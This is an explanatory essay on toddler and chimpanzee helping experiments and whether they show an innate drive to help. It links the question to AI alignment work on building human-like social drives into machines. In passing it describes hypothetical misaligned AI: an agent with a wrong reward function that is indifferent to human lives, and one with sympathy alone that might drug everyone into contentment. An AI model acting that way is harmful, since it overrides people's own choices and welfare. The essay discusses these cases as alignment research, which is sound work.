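# Toddler and chimpanzee helping experiments as tests of an innate drive to help

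## What is a drive to help, and why would anyone test for one?

In a helping experiment, a person or an animal has a small practical problem, and researchers record whether a child or a chimpanzee steps in to solve it. In the best-known version, an adult at a desk drops a marker and reaches for it but cannot get it. A toddler walks over, picks it up and hands it back without being asked or offered anything in return. Infants begin to help in this way at about 14 months, according to Warneken and Tomasello's *Varieties of altruism in children and chimpanzees* (2009). The two psychologists began these experiments in 2006 with 18-month-old children and three chimpanzees. In 2008 they reported that toddlers who had been rewarded for helping gave less help once the rewards ended.

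The toddler may want the adult to have the marker, but a toddler who likes carrying things to people, or who has learned at home that fetching brings a smile, would do the same thing. Warneken (2013), in *What Do Children and Chimpanzees Reveal About Human Altruism?*, traces the broader question of whether people are selfish by nature to followers of Hobbes, who think social norms hold that selfishness in check, and followers of Rousseau, who think people have some basic tendency to care about others. The question has recently also interested some AI researchers, who would like to build such a tendency into a machine.

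### Benefit, intention and motive

Psychologists call behaviour that helps others prosocial, and they disagree about what the word requires. In 2024 Kopp and colleagues defined it as voluntary, intentional behaviour that results in benefits for another. Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025), in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes*, want to drop the result and keep the intention. They cross intention with outcome, which gives four kinds of act. With the marker as the example, these are:

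| | The child means to help | The child does not mean to help |
|---|---|---|
| **The adult benefits** | The child hands the marker over | The child runs past and kicks the marker within reach |
| **The adult does not benefit** | The child crawls after the marker but cannot get at it | The child goes on playing |

Kopp and colleagues insisted on outcomes for a practical reason. Anyone can observe an outcome, but a researcher watching a failed attempt has to guess at the goal. Li and colleagues reply that researchers have to guess anyway, because they can't rule out lucky accidents without judging what the actor intended. Benefit is also harder to score than it looks, since a parent who buckles a protesting child into a seatbelt is surely helping, whatever the child thinks. The outcome definition also fits the helping experiments badly. The adult drops the marker on purpose, so there is no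 real problem and the child confers no real benefit. Taken strictly, the definition would exclude the toddlers whose behaviour made the subject famous. The intention-based definition seems clearly better for research on motives, but it makes the experiments much harder to design, because researchers have to infer intentions they can't observe.

Children can intend to help for different motives. A child can want the adult to get the marker only because a grateful adult is more fun to play with. For this reason, Li and colleagues distinguish "prosocial" from "altruistic", and allow that a prosocial act may come from concern for the recipient or from a wish to gain something.

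"Altruism" has two meanings. An act is biologically altruistic if it lowers the actor's own reproductive success and raises someone else's. It is psychologically altruistic if the actor wants the other's good for its own sake. An act can easily be one without the other. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is a biological altruist, and we need not suppose that it cares about the hive. A father who sits up with a sick child may care only about the child, yet he is promoting his own genes. Biologists distinguish ultimate causes (why a behaviour evolved) from proximate causes (the thoughts and motives that produce it in the individual). Natural selection acts only on what actually happens, so outcomes matter a great deal for ultimate causes, but the helping experiments concern proximate causes. Handing back a marker does not reduce a toddler's reproductive success, and Warneken says explicitly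 that he uses "altruistic" for the motivation.

The experiments test instrumental helping, which means acting so that another individual can reach a practical goal, such as getting an object that is out of reach. It differs from sharing, where the helper gives up something of their own, and from comforting, where the trouble is emotional. Warneken points out that instrumental helping requires both the ability to work out what the other person is trying to do and the motivation to help. A child who doesn't help may lack either one, so a failure to help is weak evidence of indifference.

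An intrinsic drive to help is a motive to help because the other's success is itself rewarding, whatever else follows for the helper. A child who finds helping satisfying is not necessarily selfish, because whether the helping is selfish depends on what the satisfaction comes from. If it comes from the adult having the marker, then the child wants the adult to have it.

### What "innate" can mean

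A drive is innate, as the term is used here, if it develops without specific teaching. It need not be present at birth, just as adult teeth are not, and experience may shape it a good deal. Warneken and Tomasello make a similarly limited claim, that helping comes naturally to humans, "not exclusively through cultural transmission or explicit teaching". They add that social experience and norms matter more as children grow.

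A gosling's habit of following its mother has both built-in and learned parts. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, the gosling fixes on a conspicuous object, which it then follows around. The object is nearly always the mother, but goslings have fixed on boots and boxes. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes sketches a mechanism that would produce this behaviour. A crude built-in detector flags anything roughly mother-like, and during those few hours its signal trains a second circuit to recognise that particular object. The training then stops for good, and the second circuit makes it rewarding to stay close to the object. Byrnes offers this as a plausible exercise, not as settled neuroscience. In his account, the gosling inherits the urge to follow and learns whom to follow. A drive to help could have the same structure. A toddler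 has to learn a great deal about hands, markers and people before such a drive can operate, but that learning would not make the drive itself a product of teaching.

One way to recognise an innate drive is to look for the signs Byrnes cites for a different one, the desire to feel liked and admired. That desire shows up very early, in situations where being admired gets the child nothing further, and it appears to be universal across cultures. Its strength also varies a lot from person to person, as sensitivity to pain does, whereas nearly everybody learns useful tricks like scratching an itch with the fingernails. These signs are reasonable evidence, but none is decisive. For example, children everywhere grow up among adults who drop things and smile at whoever returns them, so children in every culture could learn to help without an innate drive.

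Warneken argues that if children help only because adults teach and reward helping, chimpanzees should not help, since there is no sign that they pass on social norms or reward their young for treating others well. The argument is weaker for chimpanzees raised by humans, and the three in the 2006 experiment had grown up with humans.

### Reward and learning

The main alternative to an innate drive is that children help because they have been rewarded for helping. Reinforcement learning, a term from psychology that now also covers a large family of AI methods, makes this idea precise. In the AI version, a program called the agent tries out actions in an environment, receives a number after each outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function. Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, shows how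 strongly this rule affects what an agent learns, using the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games. Training with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing makes it better and better at winning, while the same training with the signs swapped makes it extremely good at losing.

From rewards the agent learns values, which are estimates of how much reward an action tends to bring. The simplest learning rule is

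V ← V + α(r − V)

where V is the current estimate, r is the reward that has just arrived, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 every time it hands over a marker, and α is 0.2. V starts at 0, then climbs to 0.2, to 0.36, and after ten rewards to about 0.89. The agent has acquired a learned reward contingency, an association, built by experience, between an act and the reward that has followed it. If the payments now stop, r is 0 and V shrinks by a fifth each time. Ten unpaid trials bring it below 0.1, and an agent with anything better to do will stop handing over markers. Psychologists call this decline extinction. Warneken cites a review from 1984 for something similar in older children, whose helping disappeared along with the concrete incentives for it.

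If the agent's reward function instead yields 1 whenever the other individual gets the marker, V settles near 1 and stays there, whether or not anyone gives the agent something for helping.

Real cases are harder to interpret because rewards can be learned. Food is rewarding to a hungry infant from the start, while a coin becomes rewarding only because of what it buys. Praise might be either kind of reward. So a child who helps without a reward in the laboratory may still be helping because of past rewards. The researcher has seen almost none of the child's reward history, meaning everything the child was rewarded for before the test.

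Byrnes believes that the human brain also has a reward function, made up of innate drives such as the badness of pain and the goodness of eating when hungry. He concedes that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, and that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

### Why the question arises for AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training who works at the Astera Institute, studies what he calls brain-like AGI, a future artificial general intelligence that would learn the way the human brain does. He proposes in *Two subsystems* that more than 90 per cent of the brain is a Learning Subsystem that starts from scratch, and that a small Steering Subsystem supplies the innate drives. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, calls this a remarkable synthesis. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training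 signals into the brain.

Anyone who builds such a machine will have to write its reward function, and Byrnes expects that a wrong one would produce an agent that doesn't care whether people live or die. In *Two paths forward*, a post in his 2022 series on brain-like AGI, he describes two remedies. One is to work out the drives that underlie human compassion and moral feeling, edit out things like schadenfreude and lust for power, and install the result in the machine. He argues that a good upbringing alone would not be enough, because it needs the right innate drives to act on. A loving family cannot change a rock, and people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results.

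A small group from Hamburg took up the idea almost at once. Their announcement, *Brain-like AGI project aintelope* (2022), describes a toy world with a simple learning agent and a list of more than 60 candidate instincts. One of the group's aims was to show that a few instincts can shape prosocial behaviour.

Byrnes has since narrowed his focus to two drives, which he describes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is feeling good and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same mechanism applied to a friend's feelings about oneself, and he thinks it produces pride, the wish for credit, and respect for norms. He treats these drives as a starting point and warns against copying human instincts slavishly. A powerful agent with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone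 to a table and put them on a heroin drip.

In *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes's biggest worry about the plan was that human social instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, among others of comparable power. His goals for 2026 included working out which parts of a solution people could test in advance, and how. The July post still lists test protocols among the things missing from a full plan. *Two paths forward* expresses doubt that trials in a closed-off environment would be enough by themselves, and the helping experiments don't remove that doubt. A partial check is still worth having, because Byrnes expects any reconstruction of the human drives to be incomplete, and an incomplete copy might behave well for the wrong reasons.

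### One act, several motives

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward would both lead a child, or a machine, to hand back a dropped marker. So would a history of payment, or a plain habit of fetching whatever falls. Piling up more examples of the same act does not help, and a little arithmetic shows why. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two explanations change with each observation as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(observation | drive to help) / P(observation | fetching habit)

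Suppose a toddler with either motive would return a dropped marker nine times in ten. The fraction is then 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many toddlers take part.

The way out is to find a situation in which the two motives lead to different behaviour. In one comparison that Warneken and Tomasello describe, the adult either drops a pen by accident or throws it down on purpose. The deliberate throw is a control condition, a version of the task with the same objects and movements in which nobody needs help. A child with a fetching habit should still bring the pen nine times in ten. A child who wants the adult to succeed has little reason to, and might do so one time in ten. If the child now leaves the pen on the floor, the fraction is 0.9/0.1, and the odds shift ninefold towards the drive to help. (The probabilities are invented, but the reasoning holds for any numbers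 that differ between the two motives.)

A contrast like this addresses only one rival explanation. A toddler who wanted approval and had no interest in pens would also ignore the thrown one, because adults don't thank people for returning things they meant to throw away. To test for that motive, researchers have to vary whether anyone is there to approve, and to test whether a material reward motivates helping, they have to vary that reward. Even then, they would still need to establish whether the reward behind the act is innate or learned, and whether it comes from the other's success or from something else. These are separate questions because a craving for approval could be innate, like hunger, so an experiment that ruled out every learned reward would still not have found a drive to help.

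Experimenters also cannot rerun a toddler's first eighteen months without the smiles and thanks that may have rewarded helping. A researcher who trains a simulated agent, a program that learns to act in an artificial environment, writes its reward function and can record every reward it receives. The researcher therefore knows the agent's true motive in advance, at least as far as the reward function determines it, and can test whether the experimental comparisons psychologists use with toddlers would identify it.

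## What did toddlers and chimpanzees do in the first helping experiments?

Psychologists knew before 2006 that one- and two-year-olds sometimes comfort a person who is crying, and that toddlers like to join in household chores. But the research on chores never included a situation in which the adult didn't need help, so a child who helped tidy may simply have enjoyed tidying. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, added such a situation for comparison. They gave much the same tasks to 24 children aged 18 months and to three young chimpanzees.

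### Ten tasks for toddlers

The children watched a man they had only just met run into ten small problems. The problems were of four kinds, and every task had its own control condition. Here is one task of each kind:

| Kind of problem | Task | The man needs help | Control condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object out of reach | Marker | He drops a marker by accident and reaches for it in vain | He throws the marker on the floor on purpose |
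| Physical obstacle | Cabinet | He bumps into the closed doors while trying to put magazines inside | He bumps into the doors while trying to lift magazines on top |
| Wrong result | Books | A book slips off as he tries to add it to a stack | He puts the book down next to the stack |
| Wrong means | Flap | A spoon falls through a hole in a box, and he gropes for it through the hole, unaware of a flap in the side | He throws the spoon into the box on purpose |

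In trials with a problem, the man followed a script that lasted up to 30 seconds. For the first ten seconds he looked only at the object. For the next ten he looked back and forth between the object and the child, and in the last ten he also put the problem into words, for example by exclaiming "My marker!" He never asked for help, and he did not praise or reward children who helped. In control trials he looked at the object with a neutral face for 20 seconds. Every child did all ten tasks, five with a problem and five as controls, so for each task Warneken and Tomasello could compare the 12 children who saw the man in difficulty with the 12 who did not.

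In some tasks the child also had to know something the man didn't. *Helping and Cooperation at 14 Months of Age* (Warneken and Tomasello, 2007) describes how a second experimenter let the child open the flap in the box while the man was out of the room. When he came back and groped at the hole, the child already knew that the flap was a better way in.

In six of the ten tasks, the children did the helpful thing significantly more often when the man needed help. These were the four tasks listed in the table and two others with objects out of his reach: clothespins he dropped while hanging up towels, and paper balls on the child's side of the table. "Significantly" means that a gap this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the man's need made no difference. Chance could easily produce one such result in ten tasks, but it is very unlikely to produce six.

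Clips, Cap, Chair and Tool failed this test, but that doesn't show that the children were unwilling to help. For Tool, the p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone, was 0.22. Three helpers among twelve children and none among the twelve controls would give that figure. With groups of this size and one trial per child, the difference is significant on the usual test only if there are at least five helpers against none.

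Of the 24 children, 22 helped at least once, and on average they did so 5.2 seconds after the problem arose. About 84 per cent of the helping acts came within the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or said anything. Because the children helped so quickly, it is not a problem that they had 30 seconds to help but only 20 in the control trials.

Helping "at least once" is a low standard, as the results with younger children show. Warneken and Tomasello later gave the six successful tasks to 24 children aged 14 months. Eighteen helped at least once, but the average child helped in only 28 per cent of the trials, and the group helped reliably only when the man was reaching for something. Some children groped for the spoon through the hole, as he had done. They seem to have understood that he wanted the spoon but not known a better way to get it. The wider range of helping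 at 18 months may therefore be due more to better understanding than to a greater willingness to help.

### What a thrown marker rules out

In the control condition, the man throws the marker down on purpose. A child who merely has a habit of fetching things should return it as readily as a marker he dropped by accident. The same is true of two other motives unrelated to the man's drawing. The child might want objects back where they were, or might hope that he will drop the marker again, since children of that age enjoy this as a game.

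Warneken, who played the man, made the same argument about the clothespins in the Max Planck Society's *Baby's helping hands* (2006). He said that "in another part of the test I threw it on the ground deliberately", and that the children did not pick it up. The published paper reports only that children fetched the thrown objects less often, but that difference is still enough to reject the idea that they fetched purely out of habit.

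But the marker task has a weakness. The man reaches for the dropped marker but not for the thrown one, so the two conditions differ in his movements as well as in his need. A reaching arm could draw a child's attention to the marker even if the child didn't care whether he got it. Psychologists use the term stimulus enhancement for being drawn to an object because another individual is acting on or near it. The cabinet and books tasks are better matched, because the man bumps into the cabinet doors in both versions of one and a book ends up beside the stack in both versions of the other. The children still helped more in both tasks when he needed it.

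A later experiment removed the difference in movement. Warneken describes how Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) had someone move a toy from box A to box B while an adult was either away or watching. The adult then tried and failed to open box A, which was now empty. If the adult had missed the move, 18-month-olds opened box B, where the toy was. If the adult had seen the move, and so presumably wanted box A for some other reason, the children were more likely to open box A. Children who were merely drawn to the box the adult was pulling at would have gone to box A in both cases.

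Toddlers might also treat a reach as a request. Adults often ask small children to hand things over, and a child can learn to comply without caring why the adult wants the thing. Warneken and Tomasello offer three pieces of evidence against this reading, all from the 14-month-olds. First, people usually request things with eye contact and words, and most of the children helped before the man had used either. Second, his grasping gesture differed from the open palm adults use to ask for things, most obviously when he reached with a pair of tongs. Third, in three-quarters of the helping acts the children picked up the object and immediately handed it over, so they had apparently decided to give it to him before they picked it up.

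### Three chimpanzees and their keeper

The three human-raised chimpanzees, Alex, Alexandra and Annet, were between three and four and a half years old. A keeper who spent time with them every day played the person who needed help. In the five tasks with objects out of reach, each chimpanzee had 13 chances to hand her something she was trying to get, and 13 chances to hand her the same things when she wasn't trying to get them.

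| Chimpanzee | Handed over when she was reaching | Handed over in the control condition | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0.039 |
| Alexandra | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 0.017 |
| Annet | 9 of 13 | 0 of 13 | 0.0005 |

Each of the three hand-raised chimpanzees passed the test individually, but three such animals can't tell us much about chimpanzees in general. They did not help reliably in tasks involving obstacles, wrong results or wrong means. Warneken and Tomasello then tried two more tasks that made the problem especially obvious and gave the chimpanzees more time to respond, but they still didn't help. The two psychologists suggest that an outstretched arm is the easiest sign of a goal to read. That is plausible, but the chimpanzees would show the same pattern if they had only learned a useful response to people with outstretched arms.

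Humans had previously rewarded these chimpanzees for handing over objects they were already holding, when asked. Nobody had rewarded them for fetching objects that were out of a person's reach, and Warneken and Tomasello rely on this distinction. But the earlier rewards could still lead a chimpanzee to fetch objects, in two steps. The keeper's reach draws the animal to the object, and once the animal is holding it, her outstretched hand is the old cue for a reward. Such an animal would tend to keep the object for a moment before giving it away. The chimpanzees did this more often than the children, holding the object for some seconds before handing it over. Learning from rewards is therefore a more plausible explanation for the chimpanzees' helping than for the toddlers'.

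### Reaching against reward

In *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children*, Warneken, Hare and colleagues (2007) next tested whether chimpanzees would help an unfamiliar man who had never fed or tested them, and varied the reward directly. The 36 chimpanzees lived at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda. They were orphans of the bushmeat trade who spent their days in the forest and came indoors to eat and sleep. For comparison, the researchers tested 36 children aged 18 months with an unfamiliar woman.

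At the start of each trial, a second experimenter wrestled a wooden stick away from the man and put it where the chimpanzee could get it but he couldn't. The man then either stretched his arm through the bars towards the stick or just looked at it. He either held up a piece of banana, which he would trade for the stick, or had no food. For the children, the second experimenter snatched away the woman's pen while she was writing, and the reward was a cube that set off a jingle when the child dropped it down a tube. Combining reaching or not reaching with reward or no reward gave four conditions. Nine chimpanzees and nine children took part in each condition, for ten trials apiece.

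This arrangement tests two explanations for helping. Helpers who respond to the adult's goal should hand over the object more often when the adult is reaching for it, while helpers who want the banana should do so more often when there is one.

Reaching mattered a great deal. The statistic that Warneken and colleagues report, F(1,64) = 14.52, compares the variation between the reaching and no-reaching groups with the variation among individuals within groups. If reaching had no effect it would be somewhere around 1, and a value as high as 14.52 would occur by luck less than once in a thousand experiments. Among the subjects who saw the adult reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 children helped at least once. Among those who didn't, the figure was six of 18 in each species. (The paper gives the totals of helpers, 18 chimpanzees and 22 children, from which the last figure follows.)

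Some subjects helped even when the adult was not reaching, which isn't surprising. They had just watched someone take the object away, and the adult kept looking at it, made noises and eventually called the subject by name. The adult still needed help in the no-reaching condition, though the need was harder to see. A control condition in which the adult needed no help might well have produced a larger contrast with the reaching condition.

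The chimpanzees also had little interest in returning sticks for its own sake. When the researchers left the stick in the hallway with nobody around, the chimpanzees took it in 39 of 72 trials but put it back outside only five times.

Reward had no significant effect on helping in either species, although the children, at least, apparently wanted it. When they earned a cube, they dropped it down the tube in 57 of 58 cases.

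Subjects who want the adult to succeed may not need a reward. The primatologist Frans de Waal drew a similar conclusion in *With a Little Help from a Friend* (2007), writing that rewards "seem to play no role at all" and inferring that the decision to help does not rest on a calculation of costs and benefits. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees and toddlers will help without a reward on offer, because many of them did, but it was too small to establish that a reward makes no difference.

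A rough calculation shows how poor the experiments' chance of detecting an effect of reward was. Researchers often express the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread among individuals. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect. The table gives the chance that a simple comparison of rewarded and unrewarded subjects would detect a medium effect, and the range of true effects that would remain plausible even if the two averages were identical.

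| Subjects compared | Number on each side | Chance of detecting d = 0.5 | True effects still plausible if the averages are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All children and chimpanzees | 36 | 55% | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| One species | 18 | 31% | −0.7 to 0.7 |
| One species, reaching conditions only | 9 | 17% | −1.0 to 1.0 |

The bottom row gives the most natural comparison for testing whether a banana makes a chimpanzee more likely to help when it sees a man reaching for a stick. With nine chimpanzees in each group, the researchers would miss a medium effect about five times in six. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018) reanalyzed the original data in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct* and found that reaching had an effect of d = 0.93 on the chimpanzees. So groups of nine could not even rule out that a banana matters as much as reaching. Pooling all 72 subjects makes an effect that large unlikely,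 but it could still easily miss a medium one.

This kind of overreading is common in the field. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* (Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues, 2023) examined 283 articles and found 44 titles that mentioned a non-significant result, 37 of which presented it as the absence of an effect. In the same commentary, de Waal himself warns that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He was talking about earlier experiments that had failed to find altruism in chimpanzees, but the warning applies equally to the banana result.

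Warneken and colleagues also report that unrewarded helping did not decline significantly over the ten trials, which counts against a quickly learned and quickly forgotten habit. But an agent that learned at a tenth of the earlier example's speed (α = 0.02 instead of 0.2) would lose less than a fifth of the act's value in ten trials without reward, a decline too small to detect in groups of this size. A child who has handed things to adults for months, and sometimes got smiles in return, could well lose the habit this slowly. The researchers accept that their subjects may have been rewarded before for giving objects to people, so in their third experiment they tried to create a task with no such history.

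### Helping at a higher cost

Before that, the researchers tested whether the children and chimpanzees would still help when it took more effort. They brought back everyone who had helped at least once, the children after about eight days and the chimpanzees after a month. The chimpanzees now had to climb to a raceway, an overhead passage 2.5 metres up, to get the stick, and the children had to climb over two large soft toy snakes. Nobody offered a reward this time.

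Both species kept helping, though the climb may not have been much of a burden for the chimpanzees. When the stick was in the raceway and nobody was present, they climbed up there anyway in 24 of 36 trials, but they moved the stick down into the hallway only four times.

In the second experiment, reaching no longer made a significant difference, and subjects helped about as often when the adult merely stood there. Warneken and colleagues explain this as a carry-over effect. They argue that the subjects had learned in the first experiment that this person wanted this object, so they no longer needed to see a reach. As support, they note that the individuals who had helped most in the first experiment also tended to help most in the second, whether or not the adult was now reaching. The correlation was r = 0.68 overall, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, with 0.79 for the chimpanzees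 and 0.57 for the children. It held up after the researchers allowed for the number of rewards each subject had received earlier.

The carry-over explanation is reasonable, but the correlation does little to distinguish it from other explanations. The same correlation would appear if subjects had learned a routine of giving the stick to the man, or if some were bolder or friendlier with strangers than others. The researchers also proposed the explanation after seeing the result, and they had no group of newcomers to test it on. If it is right, new subjects facing the climb for the first time should still respond to reaching.

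The contrast may also have shrunk without disappearing. Melis and colleagues put the effect of reaching on the chimpanzees at d = 0.36 in this experiment, compared with 0.93 in the first. With only 18 animals divided between two conditions, the data are compatible with no effect and with an effect as large as the earlier one. Either way, the second experiment adds little to the case for a drive to help, because the persistence it found in helpers could also come from habit.

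### A door held shut by a chain

All of these chimpanzees had helped humans. De Waal notes the objection that sanctuary apes depend on people for food and shelter, and may have learned to be nice to humans for that reason. Chimpanzees had also done badly in earlier experiments where they could give each other food. But in those experiments the potential helper was busy getting its own food, and the other chimpanzee did nothing to show that it needed anything.

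In the third experiment, one chimpanzee tried to get through a door to some food. The door was held shut by a chain that ran into a neighbouring room, where a peg fixed it to the bars. Only a second chimpanzee, the potential helper, could reach the peg. If the helper released the peg, the first chimpanzee could open the door and eat. The helper got nothing and could not see the food, which lay behind a tyre.

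In the control condition, the food lay behind a different door, which neither animal could open, so releasing the chain would not help the partner. The chain, the peg, the partner and the presence of food were the same in both conditions, so a chimpanzee that just liked pulling out pegs should have done it equally often in each.

Nine chimpanzees took part, all of whom had shown in a pretest that they could work the mechanism. Whatever they had gained from it in the pretest, they brought the same experience to both conditions. Each did five trials per condition with an unrelated partner, and the two never swapped roles, so there was no chance of a returned favour in the same situation. With nine animals, the first two trials make 18 opportunities, and so do the last two:

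| | Chain released in first two trials | Chain released in last two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing it helped the partner | 67% (12 of 18) | 89% (16 of 18) |
| Releasing it did not help | 56% (10 of 18) | 39% (7 of 18) |

The chimpanzees barely distinguished between the two conditions at the start but clearly did by the end. This change over time was statistically stronger (p < 0.01) than the overall difference between the conditions. If a chimpanzee didn't care what happened to its partner, pulling out the peg would bring it no reward in either condition, so the releases should gradually stop in both. Instead, they became less frequent only where they were useless, and more frequent where they let the partner in. A learner would behave this way if something about the partner's success were rewarding.

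That "something" need not be concern for the partner. Perhaps chimpanzees enjoy making a door open or watching a groupmate rush through it, neither of which happened when they released the chain in the control condition. The researchers did rule out the selfish motive of letting the partner in to beg for a share of the food, because no helper begged or harassed the partner afterwards.

The overall difference between the conditions is less certain than some descriptions imply. Its p-value was 0.025 on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. They had reason to predict that direction, since the first experiment had pointed the same way. The more usual two-tailed test would have given about 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. De Waal called the results unequivocal and said that they surprised even him, "probably the biggest believer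 in primate empathy and altruism". "Promising" would have been more accurate, because the experiment tested only nine animals and the result's statistical significance depends on the choice of test.

The researchers also could not control the partner chimpanzee's behaviour, which complicated the experiment. In 47 per cent of the control trials, the partner went to the chained door even though its food was elsewhere. Helpers were more likely to release the chain when the partner approached that door (r = 0.37). Warneken and colleagues interpret this as a sign that helpers paid attention to what the partner was trying to do. But helpers might also have released the chain because activity at the door drew their attention there, an explanation that Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) later tested in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*.

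### How a self-interested helper behaves

Recent work with cats provides what the experiments so far lack, a clear example of an animal that understands the problem and helps only when it stands to gain. Csepregi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs’ behaviour is more similar to that of children*, watched toddlers, untrained pet dogs and pet cats while a parent or owner searched for a hidden object. They tested 19 children between 16 and 24 months old, 38 dogs and 22 cats, according to *Cats, unlike dogs and toddlers, help you only when it helps them* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026).

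The object was a dishwashing sponge, chosen because none of the subjects had any use for it. The caregiver handled the sponge and turned away, and an experimenter hid it in full view of the child or animal. The caregiver then searched, repeating "I can't find it. What should I do?" without addressing the subject. The sponge was covered and out of reach in the first of three such trials, visible but still out of reach in the second, and freely accessible in the third. In a final trial, the experimenter hid the subject's own favourite food or toy instead.

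The researchers scored approaching or handling the hiding place, which could be mere stimulus enhancement, separately from showing and fetching, which were better signs of an attempt to help. Showing meant looking back and forth between the object and the caregiver. More than 75 per cent of the toddlers and dogs either indicated the sponge or fetched it, according to Eötvös Loránd University's *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats* (2026). The cats never approached the sponge and rarely indicated where it was.

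The cats paid about as much attention to the caregiver and the object as the toddlers and dogs did, so they had noticed the situation. They were also capable of the relevant behaviour, since they approached and indicated the hidden object about as often as the others when it was their own treat or toy. Whether they did so depended on whether they wanted the object themselves, as we would expect from self-interest. If the toddlers and chimpanzees of 2007 had been like the cats, we would expect them to have handed over the pen or the stick only in return for a cube or a banana.

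A cat that looks from a hidden treat to its owner is probably asking for the treat, so the same behaviour that counts as helping with a sponge may just be begging in this trial. The trial shows that cats can direct a person to an object, but not that they understood what the person was looking for.

The cats' indifference also doesn't prove that the toddlers and dogs acted from an innate drive. The ethologist Elisabetta Palagi, who was not involved in the study, told Mukhopadhyay that dogs and toddlers are evolutionarily hardwired to treat another's problem as their own. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the sponge trials exclude only one selfish motive, wanting the object. The person searching was the subject's own parent or owner, and people tend to make a fuss of toddlers and dogs that bring them things, while few cats get much practice at it. The dogs had no special training,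 but they may still have been rewarded for bringing people things in the past.

Another experiment with dogs had quite different results. In *Reward expectation drives dogs’ choices in a prosocial test* (2026), dogs could operate an apparatus that delivered rewards to themselves, to a human partner, to both or to neither. They were more likely to operate it when they got a reward themselves, and the presence of a partner made only a marginal difference.

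## Do chimpanzees mean to help, or is the help a by-product of the task?

A chimpanzee that pulls out a peg and so lets its neighbour reach food may have no interest in the neighbour. Tennie and colleagues argue that chimpanzees in the earlier experiments may have handled the equipment for other reasons, and that the benefit to the other individual was a by-product. They point mainly to stimulus enhancement and past rewards.

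Stimulus enhancement, the tendency to be drawn to whatever a groupmate is handling, is an important part of how chimpanzees learn from each other. In many helping experiments, the animal in need tugs at a door or a chain, and another chimpanzee can help by handling the other end. A chimpanzee that only wants to play with whatever is moving will therefore look helpful.

Past rewards could have the same effect. The chimpanzees that handed objects to people in 2006 and 2007 had occasionally received rewards from their caregivers for doing so, and occasional rewards make a habit last longer than constant ones. An animal that has always received a reward can tell from a single failure that something has changed. If it had been rewarded only one time in ten, it would often go ten trials without a reward (a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent), so the ten trials of the 2007 experiment would give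 it little reason to stop.

Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, add that keepers often train captive primates to fetch an object from their enclosure when the keeper reaches towards it and calls out. They describe how capuchin monkeys with this kind of training returned objects when offered a reward, whether or not the person was reaching.

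Experiments in which chimpanzees help each other avoid this problem but create a similar one. Researchers usually let each chimpanzee first work the apparatus alone and get the food, so that it learns what the apparatus does. In the test, it may keep working the apparatus simply because doing so used to get it food.

### Food, tokens and a chain

Melis, Warneken and colleagues had already tried to control for some of this in *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items* (2010). They tested 14 chimpanzees at Ngamba Island, the sanctuary used in the 2007 experiments. A chimpanzee could pull out a peg to release either food or a token to a partner in the opposite room, but could not get the reward for itself.

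Chimpanzees released food to a partner as readily as tokens, which counts against the explanation that their poor record in giving each other food is due to food making them competitive. The partner's behaviour mattered much more. Chimpanzees released the reward more often when the partner tried to get it or to attract their attention than when the partner was passive or absent. Melis and colleagues later calculated the size of this effect as d = 0.72.

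The researchers first trained the chimpanzees not to pull pegs idly, and gave them other objects to play with during the test. These controls deal reasonably well with the possibility that a chimpanzee pulls every peg it sees, but they don't address the objection about stimulus enhancement. Kopp and colleagues point out that the partners' requests included pulling a chain connected to the apparatus, and the chain may simply have drawn the helper's attention. A better control would have had the partner pull just as hard when releasing the peg couldn't benefit the partner.

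Keith Jensen and Josep Call, who co-authored the experiment, later criticised this kind of evidence. In *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018) recoded the chimpanzees' behaviour to separate walking to the peg from pulling it. The chimpanzees approached the peg more often when the partner was active (P = 0.010), but once there they were not significantly more likely to pull it (P = 0.219). Jensen and colleagues conclude that the partner attracted the chimpanzees to the peg but did not influence the act of helping.

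This doesn't follow, because a chimpanzee that wanted to help would decide to when it saw the partner struggling, and would then walk over to the peg, so we would expect the partner's behaviour to affect the approach. The second comparison also covered only ten chimpanzees, four of which showed no difference either way. The test could have reached significance only if the other six had all differed in the same direction.

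### One peg with two opposite effects

Tennie and colleagues returned to Ngamba Island in 2011 and used a GO/NO-GO design, in which the same act helps the partner in one group and blocks the partner in the other. The partner sat in front of a transparent box of peanuts and could get them out only by shaking the box with a chain. A second chimpanzee, the actor, was across a two-metre corridor and had access to a wooden peg.

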